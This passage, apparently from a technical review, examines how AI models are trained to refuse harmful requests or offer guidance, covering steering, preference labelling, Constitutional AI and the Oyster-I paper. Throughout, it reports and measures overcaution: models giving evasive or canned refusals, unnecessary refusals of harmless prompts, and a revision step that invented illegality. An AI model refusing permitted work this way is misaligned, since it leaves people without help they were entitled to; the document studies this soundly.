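| Replies that refuse (%) | 90.6 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Replies that name outside help (%) | 64.8 | 95.2 | 99.8 |
| Psychological grounding (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevance to the user's message (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall (0–100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

The overall score is the average of the four measures, converted to a common scale. The prompt raised it by 20 points, or 28.1%. Some of that gain was close to guaranteed, because the prompt supplied the helplines and the grader checked for them. Relevance is a fairer test because no template can provide it, and the prompt improved that too. The grader agreed only moderately well with two human raters on a sample of 50 replies.

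Fine-tuning taught the model the parts of the template almost perfectly but made its replies less relevant, because of how its training data were made. Barmina and colleagues wrote 14 replies and assigned them to 8,019 prompts, so each reply was used for more than 570 different messages on average. They then had another model write reasoning to connect each prompt with the reply already chosen for it. In OpenAI's procedure, the reasoning about a particular prompt comes first and leads to the answer. Replies in the PsychoSafe data can't depend on the details of a prompt, and the fine-tuned model learned to ignore those details. It gave crisis advice in response to factual or harmless questions, and sometimes treated victims and witnesses as if they were planning the violence.

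The prompt also almost doubled the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions, from 12.4% to 24.0%, while raising it on the dangerous ones from 63.0% to 78.5%. It lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 62.1% to 57.1%.

The fine-tuned model's results on public tests are harder to interpret. It complied with none of the 403 harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that were not in its training data. On XSTest, it refused only 15.0% of the dangerous questions and 4.8% of the harmless ones. Barmina and colleagues conclude that it over-refuses less than the original and probably treats XSTest's dangerous questions as outside its five subjects. But many of SORRY-Bench's 44 risk categories are also outside those subjects, and the model never complied with those prompts.

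The graders may account for part of the difference. SORRY-Bench's grader checks whether a reply fulfils the request, and XSTest's checks whether it refuses. SORRY-Bench's grader might therefore mark a sympathetic message with a helpline number as not complying, while XSTest's marks it as not refusing. If so, the over-refusal score could be low even if some harmless questions received crisis advice instead of an answer.

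### Steering the model as it writes

*ALTSTEER* changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes text, and leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged. Researchers have found that some behaviours, including refusal, correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. Adding a vector in one of these directions to the activations makes the corresponding behaviour more likely.

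The method uses two vectors. To get the refusal vector, the researchers average the activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average for harmful prompts that it answers. For the alternative vector, they give the model the same harmful prompts under two instructions. One asks for a short refusal with a reason and a safe alternative, and the other for a short refusal and nothing else. The difference between the averages should capture what distinguishes a guiding answer from a hard refusal. It may still contain some of the refusal direction, so they remove that component:

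$$v'_{\text{alt}} = v_{\text{alt}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{alt}}, v_{\text{ref}} \rangle}{\langle v_{\text{ref}}, v_{\text{ref}} \rangle}\, v_{\text{ref}}$$

Steering every reply would spoil answers to harmless questions. The method therefore first measures how closely the activations for the user's prompt align with the refusal vector, averaged over all layers, and steers only if the result is positive. It then changes the mix as the reply grows. At token $i$ of a maximum of $T = 512$ (a token is a word or piece of a word), the strengths for Llama 3.1 8B are

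$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = 1.5\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = 1.0\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

At the start, refusal has a strength of 1.5 and the alternative has a strength of 1.0. By token 128, refusal has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative has risen to 1.5, so the model should decline first and then explain and suggest.

Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. GPT-4o, the grader, also checked whether the alternatives were safe, and the share of them it rated unsafe rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all replies, safe alternatives rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, which *ALTSTEER* presents as the main result, but unsafe ones also rose, from about 2% to about 13%.

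Most of those unsafe alternatives came in replies that also refused. At most about 4% of the steered replies on any of the four sets offered an alternative without refusing. At least 9% of replies must therefore have declined the request and then included something unsafe. Searching for refusal phrases would misclassify these failures as successes. Starting with refusal does help, since steering with the alternative vector alone made 24.9% of the alternatives unsafe.

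The steered Llama did about as well as the original on harmless prompts, complying with 93.6% of those in XSTest and solving almost as many arithmetic problems. This is largely because the check triggers steering conservatively. About 96% of the prompts that triggered it were harmful, and it triggered on about 77% of harmful prompts.

Steering barely helped Qwen2.5-7B. The model already offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies to harmful prompts, and with steering the share of safe ones fell from 84.3% to 83.1%. The alternative vector comes from replies that the model can already write when asked, so steering can make guidance more frequent but can't teach the model which alternatives are safe. The researchers expect less benefit where a model's own explained refusals are weak, and acknowledge that having a model rewrite its reply in a second pass may produce better answers when there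 is enough compute to do so.

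## Human and AI preference labels

Preference labels show a model that one reply is better than another, whereas example answers only give it something to imitate. Whether the labels favour refusal or guidance depends largely on what the developer asks the labellers to compare. For example, Anthropic's labels in 2022 produced a model that avoided sensitive questions.

### How harmlessness labels taught evasion

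Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected two sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with ordinary work and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

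The two sets of preference labels conflicted, and a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both could learn to favour helpful answers and polite refusals in the right places. But many of the language models trained early in the project gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

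According to the researchers, a model could probably earn a very good harmlessness score by replying "I can't answer that" to harmful requests. It only had to recognise those requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Training therefore pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

Having labellers choose the more harmful reply made matters worse because the chosen reply became part of the conversation, which moved each exchange in a harmful direction. The ranking within each pair was unaffected, since marking the worse reply gives the same order as marking the better one. But beyond the first turn, the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like.

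Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The researchers proposed that labellers choose the best reply instead, so that a model could learn to explain why a request is harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called the "hostage negotiator" behaviour. This is hard to label, since some crowdworkers in an early trial got confused when they had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful reply.

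Researchers still use these comparisons. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) lists them among its training data and says that the harmlessness comparisons record which reply was chosen as the more harmful one.

### Critique, revision and AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. They replaced all human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments, based on 16 short written principles.

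The first stage produces example answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The researchers ask the same model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it points out the invasion of privacy and the possible illegality. They then ask it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model goes through this four times for each prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. (An answer and its revision can also form a preference pair, the approach behind the later Oyster-I model.)

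The second stage produces the preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. Another model reads the conversation, one of the principles and the two answers, which appear as options A and B in a multiple-choice question. One principle asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The label is the probability $q$ that the judging model assigns to A, and the reward model minimises

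$$-q \log P(A \text{ preferred to } B) - (1-q) \log P(B \text{ preferred to } A)$$

where $P$ comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. A value of 0.7 teaches the reward model that A is probably better, whereas a single human choice counts as 0 or 1. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. The final reward model learned from about 183,000 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness.

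Crowdworkers then compared the constitutional models with one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In earlier tests, they had only been asked to choose the more harmless reply. This time, if two replies were similarly harmless, they were to prefer one that explained the problem over an evasive one. They rated the constitutional models as significantly more harmless and not much less helpful. The model trained on human labels often gave canned replies to sensitive questions, while the constitutional models were "virtually never evasive".

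The comparison put the older model at a disadvantage. The new instruction applied only to these tests, and the older model had trained on earlier labels that counted evasion as harmless. Crowdworkers therefore marked it down for behavior that earlier crowdworkers had rewarded. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it was becoming more evasive. However, it improved during training on a separate scale that measured how harmful its replies were in absolute terms. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be harmless without being evasive, but it can't show whether AI labels are better than human labels collected under the same instruction.

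The guidance was also fairly limited. The wifi reply, for example, explains what is wrong with the request but offers no alternative, such as asking the neighbour for access. With too much training, the models became harsh or added stock reassurances to most replies to harmful prompts.

### Two labels for every pair

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets came from different conversations, so each pair of responses had a label for only one of the two qualities. Researchers at Peking University collected both labels for the same pair. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes their dataset as the first to separate the two qualities in this way. It has over 360,000 comparisons for each.

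Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same scheme in *Safe RLHF*. Labellers first marked each of two answers as safe or unsafe, then ranked the pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is safer because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other is complete and well organised, so it is more helpful in the sense of doing what the user asked.

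Their successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 166,800 preference comparisons. Its labelling guide favours guidance over hard refusal even on the helpfulness axis. When a user asks how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice ranks above "Sorry, I can't help you." In another pair, a user wants to bribe an official without leaving evidence. On both axes, the labellers preferred a warning and a referral to a lawyer over instructions.

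However, helpfulness labels are not safe to use alone. The guide also compares two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets and ranks one higher because it is more concise.

Four possible answers to the fireworks question show what a single overall label would lose. The ranks are illustrative, and 1 is best.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Complete and correct specifications | 1 | 3 | No |
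| B. Relevant standards, a licensed technician and a checklist, but no figures | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| C. "I can't help with that." | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| D. Specifications with an error that could set off the charge early | 4 | 4 | No |

A single overall label does not distinguish a preference for the more useful of two safe answers (B over C) from a preference for the less bad of two unsafe ones (A over D).

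A single overall label loses even more information when labellers compare A and C. Suppose all labellers agree with the table, but half put helpfulness first and half put safety first. Their overall labels split evenly, so a reward model trained only on this pair gives full specifications and a bare refusal the same score, even though the labellers agree about the merits of each. With separate labels for helpfulness and safety, the disagreement disappears and the developer decides how to weigh the two qualities.

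The comparison between B and C matters most for guidance. Labellers who judge only safety will prefer C, which is how Anthropic's first labels came to favour evasion. Labellers will prefer B only if they also consider helpfulness once both answers are safe enough.

Separate labels improved agreement only modestly. In Dai and colleagues' project, labellers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall label. The gap was larger when researchers checked samples of the labels, approving at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the single ones.

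Ji and colleagues trained three small models with each kind of label and compared them with the originals. On helpfulness, the models trained with two labels beat the originals 87–88% of the time, and those trained with one label 81–84%. On harmlessness, two labels added more than five points for two of the models but only 0.4 for the third. The two-label models also used a different training algorithm, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

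### Contrast data

Contrast data is meant to remove refusal triggers, which labelling each pair twice doesn't do. It uses the same idea as Xue and colleagues' matched prompts, but with preference labels. In *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), the research institute Ai2 describes the contrast set it built as part of its CoCoNot dataset. One prompt in the set is about how to "break into the car detailing business", which a model might treat as a question about breaking into cars.

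A short calculation shows why a contrasting pair helps. Let $d$ be the amount by which a reward model scores refusing above answering. If it looks only at the words the two prompts share, $d$ is the same for both. For the burglary question the label favours refusing, and for the business question it favours answering, so the total penalty is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} - \log \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

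The penalty is lowest at $d = 0$, where it is about 0.69 per label. The shared words then count neither for nor against refusal, and the reward model can reduce the penalty further only by using the words that differ. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimisation.

Ai2 first fine-tuned Tulu-2 7B, a small open model, on examples of requests that a model should not simply carry out. The best supervised method updated only a small set of added weights. It made the model decline more of the requests it should, preserved its general abilities and caused the least over-refusal of the supervised methods. Preference training on the contrast data then reduced over-refusal further.

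CoCoNot also covers requests that aren't dangerous. If a user asks when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, the model should correct the mistake, and if a question is ambiguous, the model may need to ask for clarification. The preferred reply can therefore be between a refusal and a full answer. But a model needs differences in wording to learn from contrast data, so this data can't help with dual-use requests when the harmless and harmful versions are worded identically.

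### Policy first, then helpfulness

By February 2025, Anthropic had a labelling rule that favours guidance directly. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document on testing and safety that accompanied the model, describes how the company generated prompts of varying harmfulness and several Claude answers to each. Automatic classifiers scored every answer for refusal, policy violation and helpfulness. Anthropic then built preference pairs with two rules:

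- If at least one answer violates the policy, prefer the one that violates it least.
- If neither does, prefer the more helpful and less refusing one.

If the classifiers agree with the table, these rules rank the four fireworks answers B, C, A, D. The guiding answer wins all three of its pairs, and a hard refusal still beats any answer that breaks the policy. Among answers that comply with the policy, the more helpful one wins however close it comes to a violation, so the ranking depends heavily on how accurately the violation classifier separates compliant answers from violations.

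To measure the effect, Anthropic had a different model write several "maximally helpful" answers to each test prompt. A refusal by Claude counted as unnecessary if at least one of these answers helped without violating the policy, and as appropriate otherwise. The table shows the results as percentages of replies, in standard mode (without extended reasoning) and on prompts outside the training set.

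| Reply | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful answer | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| Appropriate refusal | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Unnecessary refusal | 22.8 | 12.5 |
| Policy violation | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The newer model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than the older one, or 31% fewer when it used extended reasoning. Policy violations tripled, though from a very low level. Out of 1,000 replies, the newer model gave about 109 more helpful answers and four more that broke the policy. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the four violations are, which the percentages don't measure. The labels may not account for all of the change, because the two models differ in other ways, though Anthropic calls the preference training "an important part" of it.

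Like XSTest's labels, the scheme has no separate category for refusals that offer guidance. About half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies were labelled appropriate refusals, which could therefore be anything from one sentence to a detailed referral.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave consistently safe replies to harmful single-message requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also rarely refused harmless requests, but Anthropic found that both models had got worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt on its website, and planned to address it in the training of later models.

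Labels also can't remove refusals that come from outside the model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepted that separate safety classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline cybersecurity requests. These classifiers blocked fewer requests by mistake than at Fable 5's launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A user whose request is blocked can't easily tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible.

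### Who does the labelling

Bai and colleagues gave Anthropic's first labellers no written policy and let them use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that variety would make up for the lack of strict checks. The labellers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, so personal habits, such as favouring safe-sounding refusals, could have affected many of the labels.

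The Peking University teams screened their labellers and gave them written guides. Dai and colleagues started with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. Even so, the labellers could find it hard to judge helpfulness separately from harm, since this can mean rating how useful instructions for murder are while ignoring the harm they could do.

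Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels before people decided. In their quality checks, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did (83.8%). GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed 82.3% of the time, though this figure may be too high if the crowdworkers had already seen GPT-4's suggestions.

If a model does all the labelling, it can relabel the old pairs when a developer changes its policy, while people would have to start again. The danger, as with OpenAI's model-written examples, is that a single misreading of the policy spreads through the training data. *Constitutional AI* found that drawing on 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using the same principle for every label.

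Neither crowdworkers nor a general policy can supply technical knowledge. The guide for PKU-SafeRLHF treats questions as unmarkable if they need expert knowledge of coding, finance, computer science or physics. This is a sensible way to avoid bad labels, but it leaves out many of the questions where partial answers are hardest to judge, probably including the fireworks question.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classifiers scored the training pairs, and experts helped check the resulting behaviour. In child-safety tests, an early version was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. This didn't seem to increase the risk of real harm much, but Anthropic decided the replies fell short of its standards. Its experts passed the results to the training team, which changed later versions.

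## Preference pairs made by revising answers: the Oyster-I model

Preference labels can favour a guiding answer only if a model has written one. To produce such answers, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba had a model revise each answer until it was both safe and useful. They then trained a model, Oyster-I, on comparisons between the versions. In the paper, also titled *Oyster-I*, they call this approach Constructive Safety Alignment and use "pearl point" for an answer that is as helpful as safety allows.

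The Oyster-I paper argues that safety training has focused on attackers, while many risky requests come from people who are distressed, misinformed or just curious. One of its examples is a worried parent who asks about an unproven remedy for a child. A refusal leaves the parent no better informed and might send them to a less careful source.

### The model leads and the user follows

Duan and colleagues treat a conversation as a Stackelberg game, a game from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The model is the leader, because its answer affects what the user does next. The user is the follower and is one of three types. Benign users want information for harmless purposes, sensitive users raise subjects that need careful handling, and malicious users try to get harmful content. The model can't observe the user's type, so it has to estimate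 it from the prompt and context.

The payoff from an answer is

$$\alpha \cdot \text{Retention}(\theta, x, y) - \beta \cdot \text{Risk}(x, y, g) - \gamma \cdot \text{Cost}(y)$$

where $\theta$ is the user's type, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer and $g$ the safety guidelines that apply. Retention is the user's willingness to keep using the model, which the researchers assume is proportional to satisfaction. Risk measures how far the answer breaks the guidelines, and cost is the computing it needs. They treat cost as constant and drop it, then set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 2. What remains is satisfaction minus twice the risk, which they call the Constructive Score. The best answer is the one with the highest expected score.

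The game is more a motivation for the method than a part of it, since the researchers don't solve it. Their formula has no term for the user's next move, and in practice it scores one answer at a time. The next move comes in only when they prompt the model that judges safety to predict the user's next question and suggest how to steer the conversation. For attackers, the suggestions include making the attack harder and warning of legal consequences.

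### Scoring a refusal to help with Photoshop

Two evaluators supply the numbers during training. Both are prompts for QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba.

The safety evaluator first sorts the request into one of 47 risk categories, each with its own written rules. It then works out who the user might be and what they intend, adapts the rules to that case, and marks the answer safe (1), partly safe (0.5) or unsafe (0), with suggestions for improvement. Under the rules for personal data, for example, the model must oppose privacy violations, withhold any steps for committing them, point to legal remedies and advise users on protecting their own data. It must also not mention the rules, so a reply may tell a user that something is illegal without disclosing that Alibaba's policy shaped the answer.

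The satisfaction evaluator scores an answer +1, 0 or −1 on each of five qualities. In the researchers' example, a user whose thesis defence is less than 48 hours away asks for a cracked copy of Photoshop, and the model replies, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The evaluator scores this reply as follows.

| Quality | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0 | Neutral tone, but no sympathy about the deadline |
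| Willingness to help | −1 | Declines without looking for an alternative |
| Task completion | −1 | Offers no legal way to get the work done |
| Logical coherence | 0 | Consistent, but gives no reasoning |
| Richness of information | −1 | No examples or explanation |

The total is −3, which becomes 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 after adding 5 and dividing by 10. This may be too high, because the scoring instructions list a "blunt refusal" as impolite, which would make the politeness mark −1 and the result 0.1. The evaluator recommends acknowledging the urgency and suggesting legal or free tools.

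A reply that did so might earn 0 for task completion and +1 on every other quality, for a satisfaction of 0.9. These marks are illustrative. Since all of these replies are safe, their Constructive Scores equal their satisfaction. A link to a working cracked copy might satisfy the user completely, but its score would be 1 − 2 = −1. The guiding answer therefore ranks first, the refusal second and the harmful answer last.

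With these settings, the safer answer nearly always ranks higher. If risk is 1 minus the safety mark, a safe answer scores at least 0, a partly safe one at most 0 and an unsafe one at most −1. A risk weight of 2 is the smallest that prevents a safe answer from ever ranking below a partly safe one. Satisfaction then decides between answers with the same safety mark, much as in Anthropic's rules for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But when both answers are unsafe, Anthropic prefers the one that violates its policy least, whereas the Constructive Score ranks the more satisfying one higher, which could be the more usable set of harmful instructions.

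### The revision loop

Revision starts from QwQ-32B's ordinary answer to a prompt and the reasoning behind it. For a risky prompt, the model sorts that reasoning into four parts: what the user needs, what the risk is, which guidelines apply and how to respond. The last part has two lists of short strategies, one for safety (such as explicitly refusing unsafe requests) and one for usefulness (such as keeping an empathetic tone). The model then writes a new answer from these notes, giving priority to the safety strategies where the lists conflict.

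Two kinds of round then alternate:

- **Safety round:** the model reads the safety evaluator's criticism and may change one strategy in each list. It then works backwards, updating the guidelines, the risk analysis and the user's needs to match.
- **Satisfaction round:** the model reads the satisfaction evaluator's criticism and may change one usefulness strategy, along with its account of the user's needs. It may not touch the safety strategies.

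Duan and colleagues call this linguistic backpropagation, after the algorithm that trains neural networks by passing errors back through their layers. The comparison is loose, because in this loop a model reads a critique and edits a list. The loop changes no weights and computes no derivatives, although *Oyster-I* calls the method differentiable.

In the worked example, a food manufacturer asks what to add to its products to keep customers coming back. The first answer opens with "You want them hooked?" and recommends a blend of sugar, salt and fat, with flavour enhancers, to trigger cravings. The safety evaluator classes the request as a commercial violation and scores the answer 0. After a safety round, the answer becomes "I cannot tell you illegal strategies. Please operate your business legally." After a satisfaction round, it recommends layered savoury flavours, contrasting textures,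 appetising aromas, transparency about ingredients, and packaging that creates an emotional connection.

The third version is clearly the best, but the example makes the problem look harder than it was. Food companies normally try to make food that people want to buy again, and blending sugar, salt and fat is legal. The loop itself produced the second version's over-refusal, which mentioned illegal strategies. The final answer still aims to trigger appetite, and mainly drops the idea of creating dependency and the contempt for customers.

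The freeze on safety strategies is supposed to guarantee that a satisfaction round can't make an answer less safe. However, it fixes only the instructions, so a model that follows the same strategies while trying to be more informative may still write something dangerous, and only another check would catch it. The appendix also contains a prompt for improving both scores at once, which doesn't keep the strategies frozen. If an answer is fully safe but the user's rating is low, the model is instructed to "adjust excessive safety restrictions", for instance by deleting them or relaxing their conditions. This is a sensible remedy for over-refusal, but it removes the claimed guarantee.

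### From versions to training data

Each chain of revisions yields several answers to one prompt, and in each pair the answer with the higher Constructive Score is preferred. The food example could give three pairs: the refusal preferred to the manipulative first version, as in ordinary safety data; the third version preferred to the first; and the third version preferred to the refusal. The last pair is the most valuable because it directly teaches the model that guidance is better than refusal.

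If two versions have equal scores, the later one is preferred. Ties are probably common, because the safety mark has only three possible values and satisfaction has eleven. The rule assumes that revision improves an answer even when the evaluators can't detect it, and a separate test casts some doubt on this. Duan and colleagues ran the loop for two rounds on XSTest's dangerous questions. QwQ-32B's rate of full compliance fell from 19.5% to 14.0% after one round, then rose to 17.5% after the second. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it was 29.3% before and after the first round, and 31.3% after the second. The loop did much better on jailbreak prompts, which use tricks to get round a model's safety training. QwQ-32B's safety score on these rose from 0.36 to 0.68 after one round, but only to 0.70 after the second.

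In the XSTest experiment, partial refusals also became rarer and full refusals more common, which the researchers count as progress. Some of the additional full refusals may have contained the guidance the method is meant to produce, because XSTest's labels class a refusal that offers alternatives as a full refusal.

The finished training set has 33,170 samples:

- 12,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset (6,000 samples and their Chinese translations)
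- 17,550 from a new collection of risky prompts (8,775 and their English translations)
- 2,200 jailbreak attacks
- 1,420 harmless prompts on safety-related subjects

Translations make up almost half of it, leaving about 18,400 distinct samples. Only 4% of the set is harmless.

The researchers trained two open-weight models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each, they compared supervised fine-tuning with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model while also teaching the model to imitate the preferred answers. OysterAI offers the DeepSeek-based model for download as *Oyster 1 Deepseek 14B*.

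### The benchmark

To measure guidance, the team built a set of 383 Chinese prompts from real conversations and safety tests. It contains 101 harmless prompts, 182 risky inquiries from people who mean no harm, and 100 deliberate attacks. Each prompt comes with a description of the user, such as a law student or an unemployed ride-hailing driver, and of the user's goal.

The rating method differs from the one used in training. Raters judge whether each answer is safe, yes or no, against the written rules. For satisfaction, they take the role of the described user and rate how keen they would be to use the model again, on a four-step scale from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B rated all the answers, as did people trained in AI ethics and content moderation. Two people rated each answer separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

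Each overall result is the unweighted average of the results for the three risk levels. Oyster-I here means the version based on Qwen3-14B and trained on preference pairs. RealSafe is another team's safety-trained version of the DeepSeek-based model.

| Model | Safety (QwQ) | Retention (QwQ) | Score (QwQ) | Safety (people) | Retention (people) | Score (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.937 | 0.733 | 0.608 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
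| Oyster-I | 0.979 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-14B (before training) | 0.919 | 0.635 | 0.475 | 0.830 | 0.659 | 0.319 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.903 | 0.553 | 0.359 | 0.875 | 0.502 | 0.252 |
| o1 | 0.945 | 0.466 | 0.356 | 0.935 | 0.364 | 0.233 |
| RealSafe | 0.950 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.940 | 0.382 | 0.262 |

QwQ-32B scored GPT-5 higher than Oyster-I, at 0.6075 against 0.5627. The human raters gave both models 0.5004, although Oyster-I was safer and GPT-5 was more satisfying.

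Which one wins depends on the risk weight. The two scores are equal when

$$\beta = \frac{R_{\text{GPT-5}} - R_{\text{Oyster-I}}}{S_{\text{Oyster-I}} - S_{\text{GPT-5}}}$$

where $R$ is retention and $S$ is safety. With QwQ-32B's ratings, this gives 0.128 / 0.0417, or about 3.1. GPT-5 leads below that weight and Oyster-I above it, which matches the crossing near 3 that the researchers report. With the human ratings the crossing is at 2.0, the weight they chose as their default. They chose it because it separated the models well without being extreme, but a developer who cared slightly more or less about safety would get a different winner.

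The published formula ends by dividing negative scores by $\beta$, so that they can't fall below −1, but the researchers evidently apply this step to a model's average and not to individual answers. An unsafe answer that delights the user scores −1 before the division and should score −0.5 after it, yet the paper's examples show −1. The averages in the table all match retention minus twice the unsafe share to within 0.003, as they would if individual scores weren't divided. At a risk weight of 10, the untrained Qwen3-14B's average works out at −0.18 before the division, and the researchers report −0.02. This doesn't affect the comparison above, where every average is positive, but it makes models with negative averages look less bad than they are.

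### Where the improvement came from

Oyster-I's human-rated score was 0.18 higher than the original Qwen3-14B's. Its safety improved by 12 points, which added 0.24 at a weight of 2, while a drop in retention subtracted 0.06. All of the gain therefore came from safety. Training reduced satisfaction, but by much less than one might expect given how much safer the model became.

The comparison with RealSafe supports this, because one version of Oyster-I started from the same DeepSeek-based model. QwQ-32B gave that version a score of 0.553, RealSafe 0.333, and the original model just below zero. But the two teams used different data, and no model was trained on the same prompts with unrevised answers or ordinary refusals, so it is hard to say how much the revision loop contributed.

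Preference pairs had a modest effect on guidance. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.475 to 0.534, and ORPO reached 0.563. The difference was larger on Strata-Sword, a set of 700 jailbreak prompts that Alibaba also built. The original model answered 76.3% of them safely, the fine-tuned one 82.1% and the ORPO one 92.5%. The ORPO result was the best among the open models, but RealSafe was 0.2 points behind and did better than the Oyster-I version trained from the same starting model. OpenAI's o1 scored 95.8%.

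On the benchmark's harmless prompts, human raters gave Oyster-I, the original Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 more than 0.95 for retention, while o1, Claude 3.7 and RealSafe scored below 0.90. Oyster-I's result is encouraging given how little harmless data it was trained on, but 101 prompts is a small test for over-refusal. On XSTest, Oyster-I's replies were 100% safe, but that figure covers only the dangerous questions, and results on the 250 harmless ones would have been more informative about over-refusal.

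Oyster-I's guidance was also brief. Its safe replies to risky but well-meant questions averaged 252 tokens, compared with 540 for the original model.

### What counts as a safe answer

One of the paper's examples shows how easily guidance can turn into help with a harmful request. A user asks how to covertly screen out job applicants from the Chinese province of Henan. The original DeepSeek-based model suggests favouring local candidates, requiring degrees from elite universities and asking for specific local experience. Under QwQ-32B's rating scheme, this answer is unsafe and scores −1. The trained model responds that regional discrimination is illegal and offers "legal alternatives", including requiring a local dialect, experience at top firms and responsibility for business in a particular district. This answer counts as safe and scores 0.67.

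An employer could use either list to keep out people from Henan. The second list includes a legal warning and might describe genuine needs of the job, but the user has said plainly that the criteria are meant to exclude these people. Under OpenAI's policy, a stated intent to do harm would call for a refusal.

The yes-or-no label also does not record how severe a failure is. In another example, a user asks for a cruder reply to someone who has insulted them, and phrases the request as a jailbreak. GPT-5 supplies the insults and scores −1, the same score it would get for giving instructions to make a weapon if the user were equally pleased. Some of the safety gap between GPT-5 and Oyster-I may therefore come from failures that few people would worry about.

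Different policies may explain another part of the gap. Raters applied Alibaba's rules, which treat helping someone bypass internet restrictions as an illicit use. Oyster-I had trained on answers revised to satisfy those rules, and GPT-5 and Claude had not. The researchers designed the training method, the rules and the benchmark, which favoured their own model. QwQ-32B also wrote the first answers, criticised and revised them, and then judged the trained models. However, this doesn't seem to have inflated Oyster-I's result against GPT-5, since GPT-5 led when QwQ-32B judged but not when humans did.

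QwQ-32B is a weaker judge than Duan and colleagues suggest. They report a mean squared error of 0.0893 between its safety labels and the human ones, and call the agreement strong. Because the labels are yes-or-no, this means the model and the human raters disagreed on 8.9% of answers. But the raters marked only about 10% of answers unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have disagreed with them about as often. For satisfaction, the mean squared error was 0.1380, or a typical difference of 0.37, which is slightly more than one step on the four-point scale.

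### The effect on other abilities

Safety training left Oyster-I worse at understanding language. On nine tests of reading, common sense, reasoning and following instructions, Qwen3-14B's average fell from 80.1 to 77.1. The largest drops were on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge (84.4 to 74.7), and HellaSwag (86.5 to 79.4). Duan and colleagues speculate that safety training narrows the range of meanings the model can draw on, but they didn't test this. The DeepSeek-based model lost ten points on CommonsenseQA, while RealSafe, trained from the same model, lost less than two.

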